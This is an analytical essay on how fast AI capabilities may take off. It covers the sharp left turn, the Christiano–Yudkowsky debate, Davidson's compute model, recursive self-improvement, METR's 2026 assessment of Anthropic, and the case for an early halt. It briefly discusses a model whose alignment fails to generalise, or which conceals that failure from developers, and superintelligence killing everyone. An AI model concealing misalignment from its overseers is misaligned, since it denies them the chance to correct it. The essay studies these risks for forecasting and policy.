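In his 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares expects a jump in capability when some AI's abilities begin to generalise far beyond its training. It would master subjects such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific practice at its most impressive feats. Humans similarly reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He also claims that capabilities generalise further than alignment, so the good behaviour that training had produced would prove shallow and fail to carry over at about the time the system became dangerous. He named this the sharp left turn.

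One reason to expect the asymmetry is that experience corrects an AI's false beliefs and bad plans but doesn't correct its goals in the same way. An AI that misjudges the strength of steel will see its bridges fall down, but one with a slightly wrong goal can still predict and plan perfectly well in pursuit of it. Human evolution is again a precedent. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, but when people became able to reason about their own aims, leaving more descendants was not one of them, and they invented contraception.

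We can observe that people are indifferent to spreading their genes, but applying this to AI is an analogy, with some of the same weaknesses as the chimpanzee argument. Developers can inspect a model, ask it questions and test it in new situations, none of which natural selection could do with a brain. If abilities generalised a bit further with each successive model, developers would also see alignment failing to keep up in weaker systems first. So the sharp left turn is most dangerous if most of the generalisation happens within one model, or if the model conceals the failure.

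An AI system's behaviour could change completely while its capability scores stayed on trend, so a sudden change need not show up as a discontinuity on any chart.

### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano starts from the premise that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. He adds that the slightly worse AI would also radically transform the world, producing economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the better one would. The transformation would therefore start earlier, with weaker systems, and incredibly powerful AI would arrive in a world where strange things are already happening.

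He also argues that if someone can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, then someone could almost certainly have profited by raising half as much six months earlier, training an AI that could only transform the world, and collecting six months of enormous profits. In the chat he extended the idea to self-improvement. If one AI could improve itself explosively within a day, then an AI built years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have done it first.

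Yudkowsky accepted that a precursor nearly always exists, if one looks hard enough for something to call a precursor. What he rejected was the step from having most of the technology to having most of the effect:

- Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech", but nothing like 10% of the human impact on the world.
- The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.
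- Nobody launched a cryptocurrency the year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled 10% of its transactions.
- No earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth 10% of Amazon.

These are good examples against anyone who judges an earlier system by how many of the later one's components it had. But Christiano said in the chat that he had no strong view on whether an earlier system would contain 90% of the technology. He claimed that earlier systems could do practically the same thing, by whatever means. The Amazon example has another problem, because a company's market value depends on beating its rivals, and a shop nearly as good as Amazon may be worth very little. Yudkowsky needed cases in which nothing else did the job nearly as well, and flight and the atomic bomb are better examples of that than Bitcoin or Amazon.

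AI Impacts supports Christiano with an argument about copying. It concludes that copying can amplify a jump in capability that has some other cause, but can hardly create one. Once developers have trained one human-level AI, they can run a great many copies almost at once. But all software can be copied, and new software normally replaces something slightly inferior that was also widely copied. A new audio player, for example, can spread to millions of machines in a week without greatly changing how people listen to music.

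Plenty of historical evidence supports the premise that precursors exist. The premise that they are nearly as valuable as what follows them is a generalisation about technology, and AI could be an exception.

### Competition and investment

Christiano does expect some leaps, in fields where few people have been working. Before DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, took up the board game Go, a single programmer might write the best Go program. When a large, well-funded team enters such a field, performance jumps. To predict the jump in Go, he would plot playing strength against money spent on research, and he guessed that this would remove most of the surprise.

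In his view, no such neglected areas will remain by the time AI is dangerous. In 2021 he estimated that the world was spending around $100 billion a year on computer hardware research and $10 billion on AI itself, and he expected spending to reach trillions eventually. Anyone hoping to leap ahead would be competing with an industry that had already tried the easy improvements. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending jumped from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

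Yudkowsky expected the dangerous system to be a "weird powerful prototype". It might belong to the same broad family as the AI products earning all the money but be an unusual kind, on which one company could spend a billion dollars before anyone else had spent a hundred million. He also doubted that AI would earn a great deal beforehand, and expected world output to stay on trend until the world ended. Regulators and bureaucracies limit most of the economy, he argued, and greater intelligence does little to change that. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly helps when testing and approval take up nearly all the time, and AI that can build houses won't build many where the law forbids new ones.

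Christiano answered by listing things that AI could help make in large quantities, including factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors. Some governments might refuse to allow this production, but he thought it unlikely that all of them would.

This is the most testable part of the dispute, because people can measure investment and revenue. Christiano forecast that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's new programming model, would rise quickly to somewhere below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap in two. Christiano said his main update from the conversation was that Yudkowsky did not really expect AI products to start earning fortunes out of nowhere, even though he thought a world-ending AI could appear that way. Steady revenue growth would therefore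 confirm Christiano's forecast but be only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's.

### Jumps in 38 technological trends

To find out how often technology jumps, AI Impacts had examined 38 trends in about 21 areas by 2020. Twelve of the trends had at least one robust jump equal to a century or more of progress at the earlier rate. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so twelve in 38 is something like an upper limit for technology in general. The strength of the best chess programs, one of the few AI measures in the survey, showed no jump of even ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018.

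Just ten events produced all the large, robust jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, which counts 37 trends, goes through them:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, in about 2650 BC
- the SS *Great Eastern*, a steamship some five times heavier than any before it
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858
- the second one, in 1866
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919
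- the George Washington Bridge in New York
- the Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile, in 1957
- a ceramic that superconducts (carries current without resistance) at over 90 degrees above absolute zero

Several of these mattered less than their size suggests. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years. The first telegraph cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. But nuclear weapons, which are also on the list, mattered a great deal. Over a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT.

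The base rate of large jumps depends on whether one counts by year or by data point. The trends averaged 0.001 large, robust jumps per year, or about a 1% chance per decade. But such jumps made up 1.4% of new data points, and a fast-moving field produces data points quickly. If an AI measure gets twenty new records in a decade, and each has a 1.4% chance of being a large jump, the chance of at least one is about 25%. Neither figure is a forecast, because the trends cover very different periods and the researchers chose them for their jumps. AI Impacts describes the base rate as extremely low, which is fair for an average technology in an average year but less reassuring for a field that sets new records every few months.

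The histories also show how some of the jumps came about. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the quickest ocean liners then. Had it been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend, but its range was far short of the necessary 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes got faster for another sixteen years before they could fly far enough to affect the record for crossing the ocean, and by then they crossed about four times as fast as the liners. Missiles caused a similar jump. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all, and the first one to do so was bound to break the record by an enormous margin.

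Nuclear weapons and missiles are strong examples of the threshold effects Yudkowsky has in mind. Yet Grace observes that someone following the speed of rockets could have predicted the missile jump. It surprised people because few of them had reason to watch rocket speed instead of the measure they cared about. For nuclear weapons, she lists four features that might explain the jump: a newly discovered physical phenomenon, a sudden and massive investment, a late realisation that such weapons were possible, and a mechanism with a threshold. Christiano expects neither the sudden investment nor the late realisation in AI, since he thinks people will see it coming and invest heavily for years beforehand.

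The survey's counts are empirical, though they rest on patchy data and many judgements about which curve to draw. Using them as a base rate for AI is reasoning by analogy. AI Impacts reviewed the reasons for expecting AI to differ from other technologies and found none convincing, but still called the question open.

### Past doublings of world output

The four-to-one ratio in Christiano's test can be applied at any speed of growth, so one can check whether output in the past always doubled within 4n years before it first doubled within n years. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) reports two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years from 10,000 to 4000 BC, with no sign of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years.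 AI Impacts is less sure of this older case because the records are sparse.

World output has followed the pattern since 3000 BC, which favours Christiano's view. Even the Industrial Revolution, which people remember as sudden, built up through progressively shorter doublings of output. The earlier exceptions are a problem for his view, though, because the older one coincides with the beginnings of agriculture. If AI matters as much as farming did, one of its closest precedents breaks his rule. Estimates of world output in 4000 BC are educated guesses, so neither reading should be given much weight.

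Neither reading would change Yudkowsky's mind, because he thinks, like Kokotajlo, that it could be too late to prevent a disaster even before output starts to accelerate.

### Surprises in AI itself

Yudkowsky also argued from the recent history of AI. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. GPT-3 showed an unexpected range of abilities in 2020, and later that year DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes far better than specialists had expected. In his view, people who found Hanson convincing in 2008 were "caught flatfooted" by all three, and anyone who found Christiano's essay convincing was making the same mistake. He counted AlphaGo as a clear break in trend, though little in it was new compared with earlier AI.

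Christiano thought the record supported the opposite conclusion. He found Yudkowsky's views "much more wrong than right" about 2015 to 2020, to the extent that they implied anything about those years. He attributed AlphaGo's jump to a large laboratory taking over from lone programmers, and thought even that jump amounted to only a few years of progress. He did not know what AlphaFold 2 was good for and guessed that its value was fairly small. Codex seemed to Yudkowsky to have appeared suddenly at a high level, but Christiano considered it a demonstration that was still almost useless and would improve gradually.

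AI Impacts did not investigate whether AlphaZero, AlphaGo's more general successor, was a discontinuity. It noted that a single jump among AI's many lines of progress would not be strong evidence of another in any particular area. It would give more weight to a jump on a measure that researchers had already been working hard to improve. That seems the right standard for AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 as well. It is more demanding than asking whether experts were surprised, since they can be surprised by progress that was on trend if nobody had plotted the trend.

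Much of this disagreement is what Astral Codex Ten calls "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's analogy with one of its own. Some people compare AI to the Industrial Revolution and expect a slow takeoff, while others compare it to the atomic bomb and expect a fast one. Both sides support their analogies with measurements, such as brain sizes, explosive yields, speed records and estimates of output. The weak point in each argument is the choice of which measurements to compare AI with.

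Forecasts would help more, and Christiano repeatedly asked Yudkowsky for them, arguing that he should say beforehand what he expected if he wanted to claim that events had proved him right. Yudkowsky replied that his more confident predictions concerned a later stage, after AI had risen out of the "turbulence", and that he didn't know what to put on the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress. The two did eventually record different forecasts for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also discussed a bet on whether world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, but Christiano saw a problem with the terms, because Yudkowsky could not win until the world had ended.

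## What happens to the pace when AI does AI research

Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected AI to take over AI research, but they disagreed about how long each round of improvement would take. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. This can drastically shorten a warning period without any sudden jump in capability.

Suppose that human researchers without AI tools double the capability of AI software every twelve months. Once AI tools make their work 1.5 times as fast, the next doubling takes eight months. Better AI then raises their speed to twice the original, and later to three times, so the following two doublings take six months and four months. The three doublings take eighteen months in total instead of thirty-six, so anyone who planned a halt around the old pace has half the time they expected.

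### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's takeoff model, which he released in January 2023, estimates how strong this feedback might be. It places every AI system on a single scale called effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. A method that gets the same result with half the operations counts as a doubling. Effective compute is therefore a product:

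effective compute = money spent on training × operations per dollar × software efficiency

The largest models of 2022 took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Davidson started from an earlier estimate that human-level AI would need about 10³⁵, and had to guess where between those two figures AI would be able to do 20% of human jobs. Astral Codex Ten calls the considerations "hand-wavy". Brain sizes suggest a small gap between doing 20% of jobs and doing all of them, since the brains of less able and more able people differ in size by well under a factor of ten. GPT-3 and GPT-4 suggest a large gap, because a hundredfold increase in compute produced less improvement than going from 20% of jobs to all of them would seem to need. Davidson settled on a range of one to nine orders of magnitude, with the most weight around four, which would mean that an AI able to do every job needs about 10,000 times the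 effective compute of one able to do a fifth of them.

Two kinds of feedback help to close that gap. Impressive AI attracts investors, whose money pays for larger training runs. AI also does a growing share of the research on software and chips. This second effect can become very large, because training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so a developer that can train one can run many copies.

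Davidson's rough example begins with an AI trained on 10³² FLOP over four months, which requires a cluster performing about 10²⁵ operations a second. The developer then uses a tenth of that cluster to run copies of the AI. If each copy needs 10¹⁶ operations a second and is as productive as a human researcher, 100 million copies can work on AI software. Davidson supposes that 20,000 good researchers now double software efficiency every two years, or 40,000 researcher-years per doubling, and that each doubling will take a hundred times as much work as the easy ideas run out. The copies could do those 4 million researcher-years of work in about two weeks, though Davidson's own estimate is roughly a month.

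The full model has sixteen main parameters and fifty lesser ones. Davidson ran it repeatedly, drawing each parameter's value at random from a range. In the median case, AI does much of the research on AI and chips by around 2040, and the next two years bring more progress than decades at the ordinary pace. His forecast that AI will take three years to go from doing 20% of jobs to all of them comes from these runs. He expects superintelligence one to twelve months after that, mainly because human-level AI would speed up software research more than tenfold.

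The model's dates already look late, and nearly every input was a guess. But when Astral Codex Ten tried the online version, most changes to the inputs moved the explosion earlier or later without removing it. The explosion did disappear if adding more researchers hardly helped, or if research depended heavily on something AI labour couldn't replace. The model also assumes that capability rises smoothly with effective compute, so it can't test Yudkowsky's expectation that someone will find a new design that makes comparisons of compute irrelevant.

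### How much software each doubling of research buys

Investment and chip factories take years to respond to better AI. Software-only models leave them out and ask whether better algorithms could sustain the feedback on a fixed stock of chips. The answer depends mostly on a number called r, which is how many doublings of software capability each doubling of cumulative research effort buys. If A is software capability and E is all the research done so far, then

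A = constant × Eʳ

If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as good. If r is 0.5, that total has to quadruple before software becomes twice as good.

Now let AI do all the research. To double software, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But each doubling also makes the AI workforce twice as productive, for example because the same chips can run twice as many copies. The time for one doubling, divided by the time for the previous one, is therefore

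2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is above 1, this ratio is below 1 and each doubling is quicker than the last. When r is below 1, the work gets harder faster than the workforce improves, so progress slows even though AI is doing all the work. When r is exactly 1, the doubling time stays constant.

Here are the durations in months if the first doubling takes four months, hardware is fixed and researchers lose nothing by working in parallel:

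| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.4 | 1 | About 11 |
| 1.2 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | About 16 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 9.8 | 13.1 | About 40 |

Suppose a halt would come too late after five doublings, when the software is 32 times as good, and governments accept a signal after the third. They then have almost two years to act if r is 0.7, eight months if r is 1, and about two and a half months if r is 2. Progress is continuous in all three cases, and nobody could tell them apart by their pace during the first four months.

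At r = 2 the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than fourteen months. That is impossible in practice, so r must eventually fall or some other limit must take over. The example also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much, which is optimistic because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. If doubling the workforce multiplies useful effort by only 2^0.7, or about 1.6, then progress at r = 1.2 slows down instead of speeding up, and the five doublings take 24 months instead of 16. With that penalty, r has to exceed about 1.4 before progress accelerates.

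Estimating r from history is hard because research teams and their computers grew together. If bigger computers produced many of the past gains, crediting all of those gains to researchers will make the estimate too high. The value of r can also change. A field with plenty of easy improvements could start with r above 1 and drop below it once they are used up, giving a burst of rapid progress and then a slowdown.

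*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham for METR (July 2026), discusses whether the feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own model and, according to the economics blog Noahpinion, concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. That is evidence for a lower r, but it doesn't by itself put r below 1. In the formula above, each doubling takes more effort than the last at every value of r, even at 2, where it takes 41% more. An explosion depends on whether the difficulty grows faster than the AI workforce's productivity.

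### Faster programmers and faster research

For a long time the best evidence about AI's effect on research came from individual programmers. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, developers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools than without. A later trial suggested a speed-up, but METR (2026) considers the figure unreliable and probably too low. Developers had come to expect so much help from AI that the trial was missing many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and probably many of the keenest AI users. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

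Survey estimates are higher. When METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had increased the value of their work, median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. The median answer for the increase in speed was 3 times. METR had tentative reasons to think these answers were too high. The Decoder reports that 130 employees at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, answered a survey in March 2026, and their median estimate was that the company's Mythos Preview model had quadrupled their output. Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower.

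Anthropic's developers also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason is that coding is only part of a researcher's work. If coding takes half the week and AI makes it eight times as fast, the same work takes 56% of the time, so the researcher gets about 1.8 times as much done. Even instantaneous coding would only double the total. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless argues that eight times the code implies that each researcher's effective output has more than doubled. He assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimates a smaller gain for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, about 1.4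 times at the start of 2026 and then about 1.6 times.

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude carries out the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, although Anthropic's own models did the rating. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

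The share of work that is automated is a poor measure of speed, though. If the 26% took no human time at all and nothing else changed, Anthropic's staff would get through only about 1.35 times as much. Automating 90% of the work this way would give a tenfold speed-up, and 99% a hundredfold one, as long as the remaining tasks didn't take longer than before. If the share rises steadily, the pace could therefore rise slowly at first and then sharply.

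### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR tried to measure the pace of progress across a whole company, Anthropic. METR staff examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and code, including results for models Anthropic had not released, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The main estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

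Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress per year at the earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models, so Anthropic's pace may not represent the whole field.

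METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for most of it, perhaps 80%, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would have risen by only 20% without AI, so AI multiplies the company's progress by about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2).

This was more than many well-informed people had expected. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and progress had depended on growing computing power. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi.

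Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are another possible explanation for at least some of the faster progress. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that progress on three of four measures fitted two separate trends, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. But developers began releasing reasoning models in 2024, inside METR's baseline period, so their arrival can't easily explain a further speed-up after October 2025.

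METR lists reasons its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated improvements in real-world usefulness.

Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster, and that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. By his account, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most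 important contributions to training on its own, but that the pace could increase further. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The figure of two is therefore the opinion of informed outsiders with unusual access, and no other group has reproduced it.

In a document published in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. Anthropic's September documentation for its Opus 5.5 model gave an estimate of at least 1.5, and its documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer,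 unreleased models. A halt meant to begin at a twofold acceleration might or might not be in force, depending on which of these estimates an official accepted.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for missing the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. METR says this is now happening. Anthropic employees told METR that AI mostly assists people, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

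Mowshowitz concedes on thezvi that an outsider looking only at released models could see a single step up with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

### The limits set by chips and experiments

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model reported in October that they were about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence, and people who use AI tools tend to overestimate the gain. Even if the answers were accurate, the company could be moving only twice as fast, because research also has to wait for experiments.

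The main objection to an explosion driven by software is that AI research also needs computing power for experiments. A new training method that looks excellent on paper may fail at scale, and often the only way to find out is to test it on thousands of chips for weeks. A hundred million AI researchers sharing the same chips could soon draw every conclusion that existing results support, and then have to wait for the next training run to finish.

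Davidson's model represents the problem with a standard formula from economics. If research labour L and computing power C matter equally, and both start at 1, then

pace of research = (½Lᵖ + ½Cᵖ)^(1/p)

where p measures how well one can replace the other (economists write it as ρ). Davidson used −0.5, from the economic cases he thought most similar. With C fixed, ten times the labour makes research 2.3 times as fast and a hundred times the labour makes it 3.3 times as fast. Infinite labour makes it only four times as fast. As p approaches 0, a hundredfold increase in labour gives a tenfold speed-up and there is no ceiling. So a modest-looking difference in p decides whether a vast AI workforce transforms the pace of research or mostly waits for chips.

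Once research hits such a ceiling, better AI researchers no longer make the next doubling come sooner. If r is 1.2, each doubling then takes about 1.8 times as long as the last. The ceiling could still be high enough to matter to a government, since research at four times the old speed makes four years of progress in one. Better algorithms can also raise the ceiling by reducing the compute each experiment needs. They help less when researchers have to test an idea at the scale of the largest models, because those tests need more compute as the models grow.

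The technologist Ramez Naam made several of these points in September 2026, in a guest post that Noahpinion summarises. He argued that OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short stretches of the research process. Because of diminishing returns, he said, each gain in AI's ability would produce a smaller speed-up in research, and faster progress would need exponentially more computing power and money. He also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating. METR's report, published two months later, is evidence against this last claim, at least for one company. It does not contradict the others, since a doubling of the pace is compatible with steep diminishing returns later.

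Garicano and Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last. An intelligence explosion is still possible, because AI labour could get cheaper faster than the problems get harder. But the rising costs matter if the money is spent on chips for experiments, because better software can't produce more chips.

METR compares AI agents with people using a contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR counts the cost of labour, running the AI and computation for experiments. Human competitors spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The Decoder reports that in METR's earlier tests, agents often beat people on cheap, simple tasks but fell behind as budgets grew and the tasks got harder. If the same happens in frontier research, AI will speed up the easy parts first while people still do the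 expensive ones.

Dwarkesh Patel, an interviewer who writes about AI, expects AI to become capable of doing AI research. AI went from failing at basic arithmetic to outstanding mathematics within a few years, and he thinks AI research resembles mathematics because developers can check the results, and many improvements come from persistence and knowledge of neighbouring fields. He estimates that an automated researcher working ten times as fast as a person, day and night, would do about fifty times as much work in a week. This is a good argument that AI will become able to do the intellectual part of research. It is weaker evidence about experiments, which can require a data centre, unlike checking a proof.

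METR looked for these limits at Anthropic and saw no evidence that algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. Its finding deserves some weight because METR had access to internal figures that Naam, Garicano and Imas did not. But METR has little confidence in the conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

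The next year or two should be more informative than the arguments so far. If chips and experiments limit research, Anthropic's pace should level off even as Claude does more of the work, unless the company's computing power also starts growing faster. If the feedback is self-sustaining, the pace should climb to three or four times the old rate without a matching increase in chips. Even if the pace stays at twice the old rate, there will be half as much time to respond after any given warning sign.

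## The argument from short warning to an early halt

Because the warning period may be short, supporters of an early halt argue that governments should not wait for a warning sign at all. Different writers supply different parts of the argument, which has four premises:

1. Governments will not agree on any signal of danger until the danger is near.
2. Once they accept a signal, the remaining warning period may be short.
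3. The response time is long, because countries have to negotiate a halt, write it into law and build the means to enforce it.
4. By then chips, training methods and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who has them can copy) may have spread too widely for a halt to work.

Therefore the halt must begin before the signal arrives.

A late signal, a short warning period and a slow response would together cause a halt to come too late. The spread of chips and methods is a separate problem, since it could make even a timely halt ineffective. These problems could arise without a discontinuity, because rapid but continuous progress can leave just as little warning.

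On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares write that "takeoff speed doesn't affect the outcome" but that "the possibility of fast takeoff means we must act soon." Their argument that AI is dangerous requires only that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, whether quickly or slowly. Threshold effects matter to them because a government that waited until AI was slightly better than everyone at everything might have almost no time left to act. They compare this to someone who sees early hominids making fire and asks to be woken when they are halfway to the moon. After the millions of years hominids took to get that far, only two days of the journey remained.

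If Yudkowsky and Soares were convinced that takeoff would last thirty years, they would still expect superintelligence to kill everyone and would still want to forbid it, but they would lose one of their main reasons for acting this year. The speed of takeoff affects how soon they want to act, but not how dangerous they think superintelligence is. This fits Yudkowsky's denial that his arguments depend on fast takeoff. Collier expects continuous progress to allow more than one attempt at safety, so in Collier's view the speed of takeoff also affects the danger.

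### Why governments may never agree on a signal

The best-known defence of the claim that no signal will win agreement is Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced. It starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley asked groups of three students to fill in a questionnaire while the room filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups neither reacted to the smoke nor reported it, even when it made them cough. In later versions, students on their own responded 75% of the time, but students with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. People in a group try to look calm while they check whether anyone else is worried, and everyone else looks calm for the same reason.

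A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than visible smoke, but it lets people leave without looking foolish because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky predicts that there will be many signs of approaching AGI but no equivalent of a fire alarm, because people will be able to dispute every sign short of a running AGI.

He gives several reasons. Even inventors misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. The date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, so people with average knowledge will be more surprised still.

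Successes are also easy to explain away. Some people once thought a computer would need something close to general intelligence to become world chess champion, but when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers mostly learned that specialised methods were enough. Yudkowsky argues that this will keep happening, because the first impressive tasks AI masters will tend to be ones that were easier than people thought. Sceptics will often be right that a particular task didn't require general intelligence, which makes it harder to tell when they are wrong about the general trend.

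Forecasts do not settle how far off AGI is either. At one conference, a panel of well-known researchers mostly agreed that it was far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers, one of which was a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. In a 2017 survey of 352 researchers, the combined forecast was an even chance that machines would be able to do every occupation within 121 years. A random subset answered a question about machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and their forecast was an even chance within 44 years.

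He adds what he calls the law of continued failure. A country careless enough to protect bank accounts with a nine-digit number will not suddenly become competent when someone steals a hundred million of those numbers. Similarly, he expects that authorities able to react well to an ambiguous sign of danger would already have started preparing.

Yudkowsky wrote the essay to argue against postponing research on AI alignment, and he does not call for a halt in it. The argument for an early halt needs a further step, because researchers can start alignment work whenever they like, whereas a halt requires governments to act. A few governments that control the supply of chips might be enough, even if not everyone agreed.

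The history of the ozone layer also counts against the strongest form of the claim. According to the encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol*, people agreed that an ozone hole was developing while they still disputed whether nature or industrial chemicals had caused it. Governments nevertheless moved fairly quickly from asking for more research to demanding precautionary rules. But they had measurements of the hole, and nobody knows what the equivalent evidence for superintelligence would be. Even the hole was easy to miss. Burgess (2015), in *Benchmarks*, writes that NASA's satellites had detected similar drops in ozone as early as 1976, but NASA discarded the readings as instrument error.

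### Months of warning and years of negotiation

Suppose governments accept a time horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, as their signal. The signal then leaves them as long as the horizon takes to grow to 167 hours, about a working month. That is a 10.4-fold increase, or about 3.4 doublings. METR's estimates of the doubling time have ranged from about three to seven months, depending on the period and the tasks. The table uses three doubling times, and its last column extrapolates backwards at the same rates to give the horizon 44 months before models reach month-long tasks. Governments took roughly 44 months to bring a treaty into force after scientists reported the ozone hole.

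| Doubling time | From 16-hour to month-long tasks | Horizon 44 months before month-long tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 89 days | 10 months | 18 seconds |
| 4 months | 14 months | 5 minutes |
| 207 days | 23 months | Just under 2 hours |

Month-long tasks are only an illustrative danger threshold. Nobody has shown that danger begins there, and it could begin much earlier or later. The table also assumes a constant doubling time, so it leaves out any further acceleration from AI doing AI research.

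The treaty in the last column is the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. According to the *Ozone Timeline* from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned about CFCs in 1974, and British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985. Governments adopted the Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989.

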